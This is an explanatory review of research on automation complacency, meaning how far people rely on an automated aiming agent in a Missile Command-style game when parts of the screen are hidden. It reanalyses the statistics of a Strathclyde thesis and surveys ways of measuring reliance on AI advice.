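# Automation complacency under reduced visibility: why people rely more on an automated agent when they see less of the task

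## What are automation complacency, reliance and visibility?

Automation complacency is a person's failure to check an automated system as closely as the situation requires, which lets the system's errors go unnoticed. The term comes from aviation, and psychologists have since studied complacency in flight simulations and computer games. Much of this research is about how people respond to differences in how often and how erratically the system fails. Less of it is about what happens when the system stays the same but the person sees less of the task.

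In a game from the University of Strathclyde, for example, missiles fall, some of them toward cities, and the player has to shoot down the dangerous ones. A program, the aiming agent, helps by moving the crosshair from target to target, and the player can take over at any moment. About a fifth of the agent's choices are wrong, because it targets a harmless missile or ignores a dangerous one. When the screen is dark except for a small area around the crosshair, players tend to leave slightly more of the aiming to the agent, although it aims no better than in full view.

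We can't easily tell whether those players are being careless, because the darkness has also made their own aim worse, and relying on a helper that still works may be the best thing they can do. To answer the question, we need to distinguish several things that people often treat as the same in ordinary speech.

### Reliability, reliance and trust

An automated aid is a machine that works alongside a person, either doing part of a task or advising on it. An aid that acts by itself, like the aiming program, is an agent. An agent's reliability is how often it is right when it works alone. An experimenter can measure the aiming agent's reliability by letting it play without a human player.

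Reliance is how far a person leaves the task to the aid or follows its advice, and researchers measure it by behaviour. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) logged how often players of the missile game corrected the agent and how long they controlled the crosshair themselves. More time controlling the crosshair indicated less reliance on the agent.

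Researchers who study alarms often use "reliance" more narrowly. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines reliance as taking an aid's silence as a sign that all is well, and compliance as doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. A night guard relies on an alarm when he stays seated because it hasn't rung, and complies with it when he runs to the door because it has. Missed dangers lower reliance because people learn to check for themselves, while false alarms lower compliance because people become slow to act on them. The aiming agent gives no alarms, so only the broader sense of reliance is useful for the game.

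Trust needs its own measure because it is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual definition, in which John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most experimenters measure it with ratings, for instance by asking people how much they agree, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "I can trust the agent".

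Trust ratings often do not predict how much people rely on automation. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to do the task by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they had a lot to do. Daronnat and colleagues also found that changes in trust did not match changes in reliance in the missile game. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that people have handed over more of the work.

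What matters in the end is joint performance, the result that the person and the aid achieve together. A little arithmetic shows how it can conceal poor monitoring. Suppose an aid catches a fraction R of the faults in some machine, and the person catches a fraction d of the faults that the aid misses. Together they catch

R + (1 − R) × d.

If an aid catches 87.5% of faults, an alert partner who finds 80% of the rest brings the total to 97.5%. An inattentive partner who finds only 20% of the rest still brings it to 90%, which looks respectable. If the aid then fails completely (R = 0) and neither partner changes their habits, the pair with the alert partner catches 80% of faults and the pair with the inattentive partner catches 20%.

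By the same arithmetic, a good joint result does not prove that the person relied on the aid to the right degree. Warranted reliance is the degree of reliance that gives the best expected result, given how reliable the aid is and what the person can see. Over-reliance is anything above that. A second yardstick is the unaided baseline, which is how well the person would do alone with the same view of the task. Someone playing with the aid in the dark should be compared with someone playing alone in the dark, because a lone player with a clear screen has an easier job.

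### What counts as complacency

Definitions of complacency differ in wording, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that they generally share three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than is optimal or than some normative rate, and performance suffers as a result. Performance usually suffers when the automation fails and the person responds late or not at all.

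Some object to the third condition because it allows an observer to speak of complacency only after an error has got through. This partly defines complacency by its own supposed effect, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular. It also means that an inattentive operator whose aid never fails is not complacent. Merritt and colleagues report that other researchers would rather compare how often people check with how often they ought to. That comparison depends entirely on the second figure, the normative rate, which is itself in dispute.

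The crosshair log shows that players rely more on the agent in the dark, but under the three-part definition this does not yet count as complacency. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether they check too little and whether this harms the cities.

A related term is automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output as correct without checking it. A writer using a spell-checker is complacent if they stop proofreading because it has underlined nothing, and shows automation bias if they accept a wrong correction without opening a dictionary. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley grouped monitoring failures and biased decisions under "misuse", their word for over-reliance. They contrasted it with "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped, which commonly results from false alarms.

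Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency is the more natural word for a game in which the agent acts and seldom advises.

### Four things a person may not see

"Seeing less" is ambiguous because a person working with an aid can lack at least four kinds of information. The missile game has an example of each.

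The task environment may be hidden from view. In the version that Daronnat and colleagues used in 2022, clouds drifted over the screen and could cover incoming missiles. The aid's actions may also be unclear, as when the player sees the crosshair move without knowing where it will go next. One display in that experiment drew the agent's planned route from target to target. The aid's reasoning may be hidden too, so the experimenters tried marking each threat with a square that grew larger and more solid the higher the agent ranked it. Finally, the person may not know the results. A small graph showed some players how well they and the agent were doing and whether they were improving.

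Transparency is how much an aid shows of its own workings, including its actions, its reasoning and what it expects to happen. Much of the large literature on transparency is about improving situation awareness, meaning how well a person knows what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Visibility is how much of the task environment the person can perceive, regardless of what the aid shows of itself. The 2022 experiment varied the displays and left the clouds in place, whereas the dark screen hides the surroundings and leaves the agent unchanged. Losing sight of the surroundings raises the question of complacency under reduced visibility.

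Information about the agent and information about the environment are harder to separate in a real display than in theory. One of the 2022 displays traced the missiles' paths to explain why the agent aimed where it did, but those paths also showed the player where the missiles were going. Darkness hides part of the environment, including missiles that the agent has wrongly ignored, so the player misses some of the agent's mistakes and could come to think better of it for that reason alone.

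### From incident reports to the laboratory

The term "complacency" began as a label for problems in cockpits. By 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aircraft incidents, had a code for it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the coding manual, which described complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" and attributed it to an unjustified assumption that the system was in order.

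Some accidents showed how automation could encourage such an assumption. When one engine of a China Airlines jet lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. A case like this cannot establish how closely the pilots had been watching, or how closely pilots watch on uneventful flights. Parasuraman and colleagues complained in 1992 that the term "complacency" was still poorly defined. To measure it, researchers needed a task in which they could make the automation fail at set times and count what people missed.

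Later work started from the experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The 1992 report describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults, and gives the procedure in detail.

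Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in each ten-minute block, and each made the pointer on one of four gauges drift off centre. If the routine detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the problem within four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. They also said that the routine was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching any malfunctions it missed.

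The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of that group and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability over the automated blocks was about 72% for both groups.

The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, which holds that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and that similar encounters harden that view. A routine that performs consistently should therefore make people more complacent than one whose performance keeps changing. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks, as predicted. After the fourth block, people with the changeable routine were catching more than 80% of its misses. The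 detection rate of people with the constant routine stayed low, even though both groups had done similarly well when they watched the gauges without automation. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

The instruction to concentrate on steering and fuel surely drew some attention away from the gauges, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups because both received it.

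### Why the other tasks matter

In their second 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so participants only had to watch the gauges. Participants then detected the automated routine's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The poor detection in the first experiment therefore occurred when people had other tasks to do, and wasn't explained by an inability to see the pointers or by boredom with the gauges.

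Parasuraman and Manzey built their 2010 review around this observation. In their account, a person with several things to do has limited attention and tends to give it to the manual tasks rather than the one a machine is already doing. How strongly this happens depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. Merritt and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey also allowed that this strategy may be rational, particularly when the aid is highly reliable. The drawback is that when the aid errs, the person may notice the error late or never.

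Eye-movement studies are consistent with this account. In the research that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But when two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the display, where people could hardly avoid looking at it, complacency persisted. Merritt and colleagues infer that where people look does not fully explain complacency, and that people can withdraw attention from something in plain view.

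This account assumes that the information is available to anyone who attends to it. The gauges in the flight simulation were always visible, so participants could have seen the drifting pointer at a glance. In the darkened missile game, a glance reveals very little. A player who doesn't check the far side of the screen may have stopped attending to it or may have found that looking there is no longer useful, and both look the same to an observer.

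### When reliability stands still

The usual explanation for why people rely on an aid is that it is reliable. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues note in *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* that earlier research had identified an agent's performance as a key influence on trust, and Tan and colleagues (2026) still say that high past reliability may foster complacency. Although incomplete, the explanation is sensible, because people who have watched a machine succeed many times have reason to watch it less.

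Even the founding experiment fitted it imperfectly. Within the constant group, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose automated routine missed two malfunctions in a block and people whose routine missed seven, a result they called somewhat surprising. With only two dozen participants spread over four schedules, the experiment could have missed a real difference. It did find a difference between groups whose aids were equally reliable on average but followed different patterns of performance over time, and this pattern affected how closely people watched the aid.

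With the dark screen, neither the level nor the pattern of the agent's reliability has to change. The program, its error rate and the controls are the same as in daylight, and only the player's view is different. If players still hand over more of the aiming, something other than the agent's reliability must be the reason.

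## What happened when the screen was hidden and the agent stayed the same?

Ninety-six people played the missile game online with the same aiming agent, first with a clear screen and then with parts of it hidden in four different ways. Daronnat (2021) describes the experiment in full in a University of Strathclyde doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Daronnat ran the experiment with Leif Azzopardi and Martin Halvey, and their shorter paper, *Investigating the Impact of Visual Environmental Uncertainty on Human-Agent Teaming*, appeared in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's October 2021 meeting.

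When the screen was hidden, players rated the agent as more trustworthy and steered slightly less themselves. Daronnat took this as a sign of complacency. The difference in trust is fairly large, but the difference in steering is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### The game and its agent

Daronnat modelled the game on *Missile Command*, a 1980 Atari arcade game, and placed four cities at the bottom of the screen. The player steers the crosshair with the arrow keys and fires with the space bar. A projectile then flies from a gun turret to the marked spot and explodes, destroying any missile within a small circle. Since the projectile takes time to arrive, the player has to aim where the missile will be.

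The agent moves the crosshair at the same speed as the player, but only the player can fire. Daronnat chose this design so that people would have to keep watching, because even someone who never touches the arrow keys has to decide when to shoot.

Every missile in the dark-screen experiment was a threat, whereas Daronnat and colleagues included harmless ones in the 2022 version of the game. The agent could detect every missile and made errors only in its aim. For each target, the program calculated the ideal aiming point and then shifted it by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. A wider distribution made the agent less accurate.

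Daronnat set the agent's average accuracy at 80%. In simulations without a human player, Daronnat also adjusted the game until the agent destroyed an average of seven in ten incoming missiles (a recall of 0.7). The thesis does not explain why the two figures differ, but an agent that aims well can still run out of time to reach every missile.

None of the occlusions affected the agent, because it did not use the picture on the screen. It read each missile's position and speed, the turret's position and the projectiles' speed directly from the game. From these it worked out where the missile was heading, how far away that point was and how long a projectile would take to reach it. Daronnat notes that the agent "continued to function" whatever the player could see. When the screen was hidden, the agent therefore had far more information than the player, which matters when judging how much reliance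 was warranted.

### Four ways of hiding the screen

When the top half of the screen was hidden, players could not see a missile until it was halfway down, so they had less time to react. When the bottom half was hidden, they saw each missile appear but then had to remember its course and guess where it was. In other sessions, two clouds drifted from left to right, covering a quarter of the screen at the top and a quarter at the bottom, so players could get a better view by waiting.

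Darkness covered the screen except for a small area around the crosshair. Daronnat wanted to see whether people would rely on what the agent showed them or take over the crosshair and search for missiles themselves.

In the session with the hidden screen, the screen was hidden for only half of each 90-second level. The session had two levels, one easier and one harder, so each player spent about a minute and a half without a view of the game. The scores for that session also include a minute and a half of clear view.

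Daronnat recruited UK residents aged 21 to 31 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £5.50 for about 45 minutes. Daronnat divided the players into two groups to vary how much they had to keep track of. In the low-complexity group, missiles came one at a time, every six seconds in the easier level and every three in the harder one. In the high-complexity group, they came three at a time, every five or four seconds. The thesis also describes the high-complexity missiles as faster, but the speeds it lists for them are lower (30 to 80 pixels per second, against 60 to 140).

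After a two-minute tutorial, everyone played two sessions on a clear screen, one with the agent and one without it. They then played four sessions with occlusions, in an order that varied from player to player.

### What Daronnat measured

Daronnat measured reliance by control time in seconds, so less control time means more reliance on the agent. The measure evidently counted only the time the player spent steering, because people playing alone accumulated just 34.5 seconds.

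Three scores describe how well the player and the agent did together:

recall = missiles destroyed ÷ incoming missiles

precision = missiles destroyed ÷ shots fired

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall matters most for protecting the cities, because every missile that gets through hits one. Wasted shots lower precision, and F1 combines precision and recall.

After each session, players rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 7. They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and frustration that gives a workload score out of 100. To test situation awareness, Daronnat froze the game partway through, hid everything on the screen and asked how many missiles had been in the top half and how many in the bottom.

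The table gives the averages across both groups, as Daronnat reports them.

| Session | Control time (seconds) | Trust (1–7) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, clear view | 34.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 57.2 |
| Agent, clear view | 24.0 | 3.49 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 58.4 |
| Agent, clouds | 23.7 | 3.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 59.9 |
| Agent, darkness | 22.5 | 4.11 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 58.0 |
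| Agent, top half hidden | 25.1 | 3.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 58.0 |
| Agent, bottom half hidden | 22.3 | 3.64 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 59.1 |

### Steering, trust and missed missiles

Having an agent changed how long players steered much more than hiding the screen did. With a clear view, they steered for about ten seconds less when the agent was there. Darkness reduced steering time by another 1.5 seconds, and hiding the bottom half of the screen reduced it by 1.7. The clouds made almost no difference. When the top half was hidden, players steered for 1.1 seconds longer than with a clear view.

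Average trust was higher under all four occlusions than on the clear screen, and highest in the dark. Daronnat had predicted the opposite, because earlier research suggested that people trust a system more when they can see what is going on.

On a clear screen, the agent raised recall only from 0.75 to 0.77, and players used more shots per hit, so their F1 score was lower than when they played alone. In darkness, recall fell to 0.72 while precision hardly changed. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of shots fired, about 135 per hundred missiles in clear view and 129 in the dark. Players in the dark seem to have lost missiles mainly because they never fired at them, since they wasted no more shots than in clear view.

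Reported workload did not differ significantly between the types of occlusion. If players were leaving more of the steering to the agent when the screen was hidden, they did not report that this made the game easier.

The answers about missile numbers are harder to interpret. Players underestimated the number in the bottom half more when that half was hidden than when the top was, as one would expect. Their guesses varied most in the dark, but Daronnat found no significant difference in situation awareness between darkness and clouds. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it keeps the sign of each error, so opposite errors can cancel out in the average. If one player guesses three missiles too many and another guesses three too few, the average error is zero, just as if both had been right.

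### What the players said about it

At the end, players read a description of each occlusion and wrote how it had affected their "ability to play and rely on the agent". Three coders not involved in the study sorted the answers into categories. For darkness, they applied the label for increased reliance 213 times and the one for decreased reliance 27 times. (These counts are larger than the number of players, presumably because they combine the three coders' decisions.) The corresponding counts were 153 and 62 for clouds, 147 and 39 for the hidden bottom half, and 108 and 72 for the hidden top half.

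These accounts fit the control times fairly well. Players' answers leaned most toward increased reliance in darkness, followed by the hidden bottom half, the clouds and the hidden top half. Control times give nearly the same order, with only darkness and the hidden bottom half swapped. The two measures disagree when the top half was hidden: more players said they relied on the agent more than said they relied on it less, but on average players steered more.

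The coders did not always agree on which answers described increased reliance. Daronnat reports a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54 for that label, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The question also mentioned reliance, which may have prompted players to bring it up. Even so, many players were aware of relying on the agent when the screen was hidden. Their awareness is more consistent with a decision to give the agent more of the task than with a lapse of attention, although people can notice a lapse afterwards.

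### Daronnat's reading, and the hidden top half

Daronnat argues that when the screen was hidden, players could have overridden the agent and swept the crosshair across the screen to find missiles, but they tended to rely on what the agent showed them. Daronnat suggests that having to focus on one small area may be enough to make people forget what is happening elsewhere. In Daronnat's view, the result shows "how easily complacency can set in" when crucial information is out of sight, even though the agent performs as before.

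This argument is strongest when the screen is dark. When the screen is clear, a player can watch the missiles while the agent steers, so control time is a weak measure of how closely they are watching. In the dark, the lit area moves with the crosshair, so a player can look elsewhere only by taking over the steering. A player who steers less is therefore also searching less. This also makes control time harder to compare between conditions, because in the dark it includes time spent looking for missiles as well as correcting the agent's aim.

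Hiding the top half of the screen had the opposite effect. Players relied on the agent less than under the other occlusions, and recall was the highest in the experiment. The result surprised Daronnat because new missiles appear at the top, and players need to see them early to plan ahead. Daronnat suggests that having less time kept people alert, and that some kinds of occlusion can therefore reduce complacency.

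The experiment did not test a more ordinary explanation. On a screen 720 pixels high, even the fastest missile took more than two seconds to cross the visible lower half, and the crosshair could cover that distance in less than half a second, so players still had time to aim. The missiles they could see were also closer to the turret, so projectiles reached them sooner and players had to guess less. The agent could target missiles that were still hidden, and a player who wanted to shoot a visible one had to bring the crosshair back down. That would increase control time even if players were no more vigilant.

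Trust does not easily explain what happened when the bottom half of the screen was hidden. Players steered least in that condition, but they trusted the agent only slightly more than on the clear screen and significantly less than in the dark. Across the experiment, people who gave higher trust ratings tended to steer less, but the correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

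### How firm are the differences?

A drop from 24.0 to 22.5 seconds is about 6%. The effect of darkness may be larger, since the screen was dark for only half of the session. If the whole drop occurred in that half, and players would otherwise have steered equally in both halves, they steered about 12% less while the screen was dark, which is still a modest change.

Daronnat's overall test is poor evidence that hiding the screen changed reliance. It found that the type of session had a large effect on control time, but an effect that large makes sense only if the test included the session without an agent, where people naturally steered much more. If the test had covered only the five sessions with the agent, Daronnat's follow-up test should have found a far clearer difference between darkness and the hidden top half than it did.

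The follow-up tests compare the occlusions with one another. Players steered significantly more with the top half of the screen hidden than with the bottom half hidden or in the dark. Daronnat reports no follow-up test of any occlusion against the clear screen, which is the comparison that would show whether people rely more when they see less.

We can roughly estimate the result. A t statistic is the size of a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With 96 people, a t of about 2 is usually significant. The 2.6-second difference between darkness and the hidden top half had a t of 2.73, so its standard error was about 0.96 seconds. If the difference between darkness and the clear screen was about as variable, its t would be 1.5 ÷ 0.96, or roughly 1.6, which is below 2. The same calculation for the hidden bottom half gives about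 1.4.

The evidence for a change in trust is much stronger. Players trusted the agent 0.47 points more in the dark than when the bottom half was hidden (t = 3.37). If the difference between darkness and the clear screen was similarly variable, its t would be about 4.4. A similar estimate gives a t of about 3.4 for the drop in recall from the clear screen to darkness. So players probably trusted the agent more in the dark session than in the clear one, and the pair probably did worse, but we can't be confident that players relied on the agent more.

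Some of the p-values in the thesis are also wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Daronnat gives p-values below 0.0001 for both significant comparisons of control time, but with 96 players their t statistics of 2.73 and 2.38 correspond to about 0.008 and 0.02. The usual correction for making six comparisons among four occlusions multiplies each p-value by six. After this correction, the difference between darkness and the hidden top half is barely significant, at about 0.045, and the difference between the two hidden halves is no longer significant.

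The performance results also contain errors. For example, Daronnat reports that complexity had a highly significant effect on F1 scores, with an F statistic of 0.77. An F below 1 means that the groups differed less than we would expect by chance, so the effect cannot be significant in this kind of test. The recall advantage when the top half was hidden does not depend on these errors, since its t statistics against the other three occlusions were between 4.7 and 6.4.

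Several of Daronnat's statements do not match the averages:

- Daronnat writes that players corrected the agent for much longer under every kind of occlusion. They did so only when the top half was hidden.
- A caption puts trust highest under the clouds, although it was higher both in the dark and when the top half was hidden.
- Daronnat describes recall in the dark as significantly lower than in any other condition. It was the same when the bottom half was hidden.
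- According to the conclusion of the thesis, occlusions that forced people to react quickly also increased their workload. The average workload with the top half hidden was slightly lower than on the clear screen.

The averages are therefore a better guide to the experiment than the text around them, though none of this means that the data are bad.

### The clear screen came first

Every player first played with the agent in the clear-view session. By the time the screen went dark, they had played at least two sessions and spent three minutes with the agent. Any comparison between the clear screen and an occlusion therefore also compares beginners with players who have had some practice.

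Familiarity alone could explain why trust was higher under all four occlusions, including the one in which people relied on the agent less. It could also have made players steer less once they had learned when the agent's aim was good enough. Practice could have improved their shooting, which would hide some of the harm from the occlusions. Practice alone may also explain why recall was slightly higher with the top half hidden (0.79) than on the clear screen (0.77).

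Practice is a much weaker explanation for differences among the occlusions, because Daronnat varied their order. Players steered less in the dark than with the top half hidden, and trusted the agent more in the dark than with the bottom half hidden, but these comparisons do not show a simple relationship between seeing less and relying more. Which part of the screen was hidden seems to have mattered at least as much as how much was hidden. The top and bottom halves were equal in area, yet control times with one or the other hidden differed by 2.8 seconds, nearly twice the difference between darkness and the clear screen.

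### Nobody played alone in the dark

Daronnat concludes that complacency lowered performance in the dark, but also writes in the same chapter that relying less on the agent was an ineffective way to cope with the darkness. The experiment can't establish either claim, because the players decided how much to steer. Darkness also makes missiles harder to hit whoever is steering, so recall could have fallen for that reason alone.

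Players never played on the dark screen without an agent, so their unaided score there is unknown. Their only session without an agent was on a clear screen, where they destroyed 75% of the missiles. If they would have scored only a little lower in the dark, they had good reason to take over more often, but if they would have scored far lower, leaving the steering to the agent was sensible.

Daronnat also does not report how often players left a bad aim uncorrected. Parasuraman and colleagues could count such failures directly in their flight simulations. Control time cannot be used to count them because it combines the time players spent correcting poor shots, spoiling good ones and looking for missiles. A fall in the total could come from any of the three.

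The closest thing to a benchmark is the agent's score when it played alone in simulations, where it destroyed about 70% of the missiles. When the screen was hidden, the player and the agent together destroyed 72%.

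## How can an experiment tell reliance apart from reliability?

One more session of the missile game, with a dark screen and no agent, would have shown how much the darkness itself harmed players' aim. The basic plan of the experiment was still sound, because if experimenters keep the agent the same and change only what people can see, a change in the agent cannot explain any change in behaviour. But hiding part of a task seldom changes only what people see. It also makes the task harder and hides some of the agent's mistakes, and it may make the agent perform worse.

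### Ruling out other explanations

If a person and an aid depend on the same view, both can become less accurate when that view gets worse. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort pictures into 16 categories at eight levels of visual noise. People could see an AI classifier's suggestions on three-quarters of the pictures. But the classifier worked from the same noisy pictures and did badly on many of the ones people were unsure about. If people follow such an aid less as the noise increases, they may be reacting to worse advice. Experimenters can rule this out by running the aid alone under every viewing condition and confirming that its accuracy stays the same.

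Even when agents have equal average scores, one player's agent may happen to make an error in the first minute while another's does well for an hour. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that a single early error affected how much people checked an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated control room. Among the 44 participants who used the aid for two hours, those who saw it fail at the start went on to check 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Experimenters can give everyone the same experience of errors by scripting which ones the aid makes and when. This is easy when the aid answers one question at a time. In a continuous game, a recording of the agent stops making sense once the player shoots down a missile that the recorded agent was about to target. A workable compromise is to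 attach the error to the missile, so that the agent's aim at missile 17 is always off by the same distance in the same direction.

An unaided baseline at each level of visibility shows how people's behaviour changes when there is no aid to rely on. For example, players with the agent might steer for 24 seconds in clear view and 22 seconds in the dark, while people playing alone steer for 34 and 30 seconds. Players with the agent would then be doing about 71% of their usual steering in clear view and 73% in the dark, so they would not be handing over more of the work in the dark. Without the baseline, the drop from 24 to 22 seconds would look like greater reliance.

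Practice is another rival explanation, so experimenters vary the order of the conditions. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, used a Williams square, a set of orders in which each condition follows every other condition equally often. This spreads the effects of practice evenly across the conditions but doesn't remove them. Someone who has already learned with full visibility how often the agent misses can use that knowledge when visibility is reduced, unlike someone who starts with reduced visibility. Experimenters can check for this by comparing only each person's first session.

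Difficulty is the hardest thing to equalise. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may rely on automation because they have no attention to spare, whatever they think of it. If darkness makes the game more demanding, players might rely on the agent for that reason, as they would in any demanding game. A fair comparison would be a clear screen with missiles fast enough that people playing alone score as badly as they do in the dark. If players still leave more to the agent in the dark, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. This control narrows the question, though, because making the task harder may be one of the main ways poor visibility increases reliance.

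### Time at the controls

In their 2021 experiment, Daronnat and colleagues had 30 people at the University of Strathclyde play with agents that differed in accuracy and predictability. A predictable agent's aim was always off in the same direction, for example above and to the right of the target, while an unpredictable agent's aim could be off in any direction. The experimenters tuned the agents in simulations without a human player until the two accurate agents each destroyed about 70% of the missiles and the two inaccurate agents each destroyed about 30%. (The method section attaches these figures to the wrong agents, but the results and their 2020 version of the paper make the intended pairing clear.) Participants also played with a perfect agent and with no agent.

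| Agent | Control time (seconds) | Recall | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 0.64 | – |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable | 27.7 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, predictable | 24.2 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| Accurate, unpredictable | 10.6 | 0.72 | 6.3 |
| Accurate, predictable | 5.3 | 0.82 | 7.8 |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.98 | 10.6 |

Players spent half as long steering with the predictable accurate agent as with the unpredictable one, even though the two agents performed equally well on their own. Reliance can therefore change a great deal while reliability stays the same. The difference was smaller with the inaccurate agents, and the paper's text and table disagree about whether it was statistically significant. Sessions with no agent and with a perfect agent provide baselines for these times. Players steered about as long with either inaccurate agent as with no agent, so they were hardly relying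 on it.

When matching the agents, the experimenters took a non-significant t-test as evidence that two agents were equally good. But that result can also mean that they simulated too few games to detect a difference. A better method is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the real one is smaller.

Agents that do equally well alone may also differ in how useful they are to a partner. A player who knows that the crosshair always sits a little too high and too far right can quickly correct it. Recall was higher with the predictable agent, so its partners had good reason to leave it more of the work.

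Control time can't distinguish many short corrections from a few long ones, and Daronnat and colleagues suggest that later experiments also record the number of corrections and the time people spend watching without steering. Control time may also miss small changes in reliance. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal that people are reluctant to switch between manual and automatic control. If so, they would take over only once their doubts outweighed that reluctance.

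### Agreement and switching

How often people end up with the same answer as an aid can be a very misleading measure of how much they rely on it, because two accurate parties will often agree without influencing each other. Suppose a person and an aid each answer 80% of a series of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% even if the person never looks at the advice.

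Now make the questions harder to see, so that the person alone is right only 60% of the time while the aid still manages 80%. Without any influence they would agree on 48% + 8% = 56% of the questions. If an experimenter observes 68% agreement in both conditions, reliance appears not to have changed. But we can estimate how often people gave up their own answer when the aid disagreed:

share of disagreements in which the person switched = (A − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

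Here A is the observed agreement and A₀ is the agreement expected without influence. The share is zero in clear view and 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 27%, in poor visibility, so reliance rose greatly even though the agreement rates were identical. The formula assumes that people keep an answer when the aid confirms it. It also assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the aid's, which is often unrealistic because people and machines tend to find some of the same questions hard.

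Experimenters usually separate reliance from reliability by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then counting how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure. A count of switches doesn't show whether people switched at the right times, so ten of the papers used two further measures. Relative AI reliance counts the cases in which people who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice, and relative self-reliance counts those in which people who started with a right answer resisted wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats following good advice and rejecting bad advice as separate requirements.

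Two people can rely on an aid equally often and get very different results. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability of following the recommendation and treat the ability to tell good advice from bad separately. If an aid is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, someone who follows it 80% of the time and rejects only its mistakes gets everything right. Someone who follows it equally often but chooses at random when to reject it gets 68% right. Hiding part of the task could well make people worse at telling good advice from bad without changing how often they follow the aid.

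Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice changes how they treat the advice. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared radiology sessions in which the AI's findings appeared at the start with sessions in which participants first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. *Thinking Twice* (2026) reports a related effect among 130 people solving brain teasers, some of them with ChatGPT. People who had to try alone before using ChatGPT then wrote more prompts and did better than those who had it from the start. An experiment that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate how much people rely on advice that is available from the start.

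Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate switching without asking. Their participants classified noisy pictures, with an AI's suggestions in some blocks and without them in others. From the unaided blocks, the researchers estimated each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, which together give the probability p that the person would have been right alone. When the AI is right, the person can reach the correct answer unaided or by switching:

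probability of a correct final answer = p + (1 − p) × s

where s is the probability of switching. If someone would have been right 60% of the time but is right 80% of the time when the AI is, s is 0.5. The estimates from 60 people who saw the advice at once resembled the switching that the researchers observed directly among 75 others who answered first. The method depends on unaided answers under the same viewing conditions, so a study of visibility would need them at every level.

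### Checks, glances and first failures

People can also accept an aid's answer after checking it carefully, so neither agreement nor switching shows whether they checked. Manzey and colleagues measured checking directly, using a method they credit to Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). They simulated the life-support system of a space capsule, which could develop nine kinds of fault. Participants had to click on each tank level, flow rate or history graph to see it for ten seconds, so the simulation recorded every look at the data.

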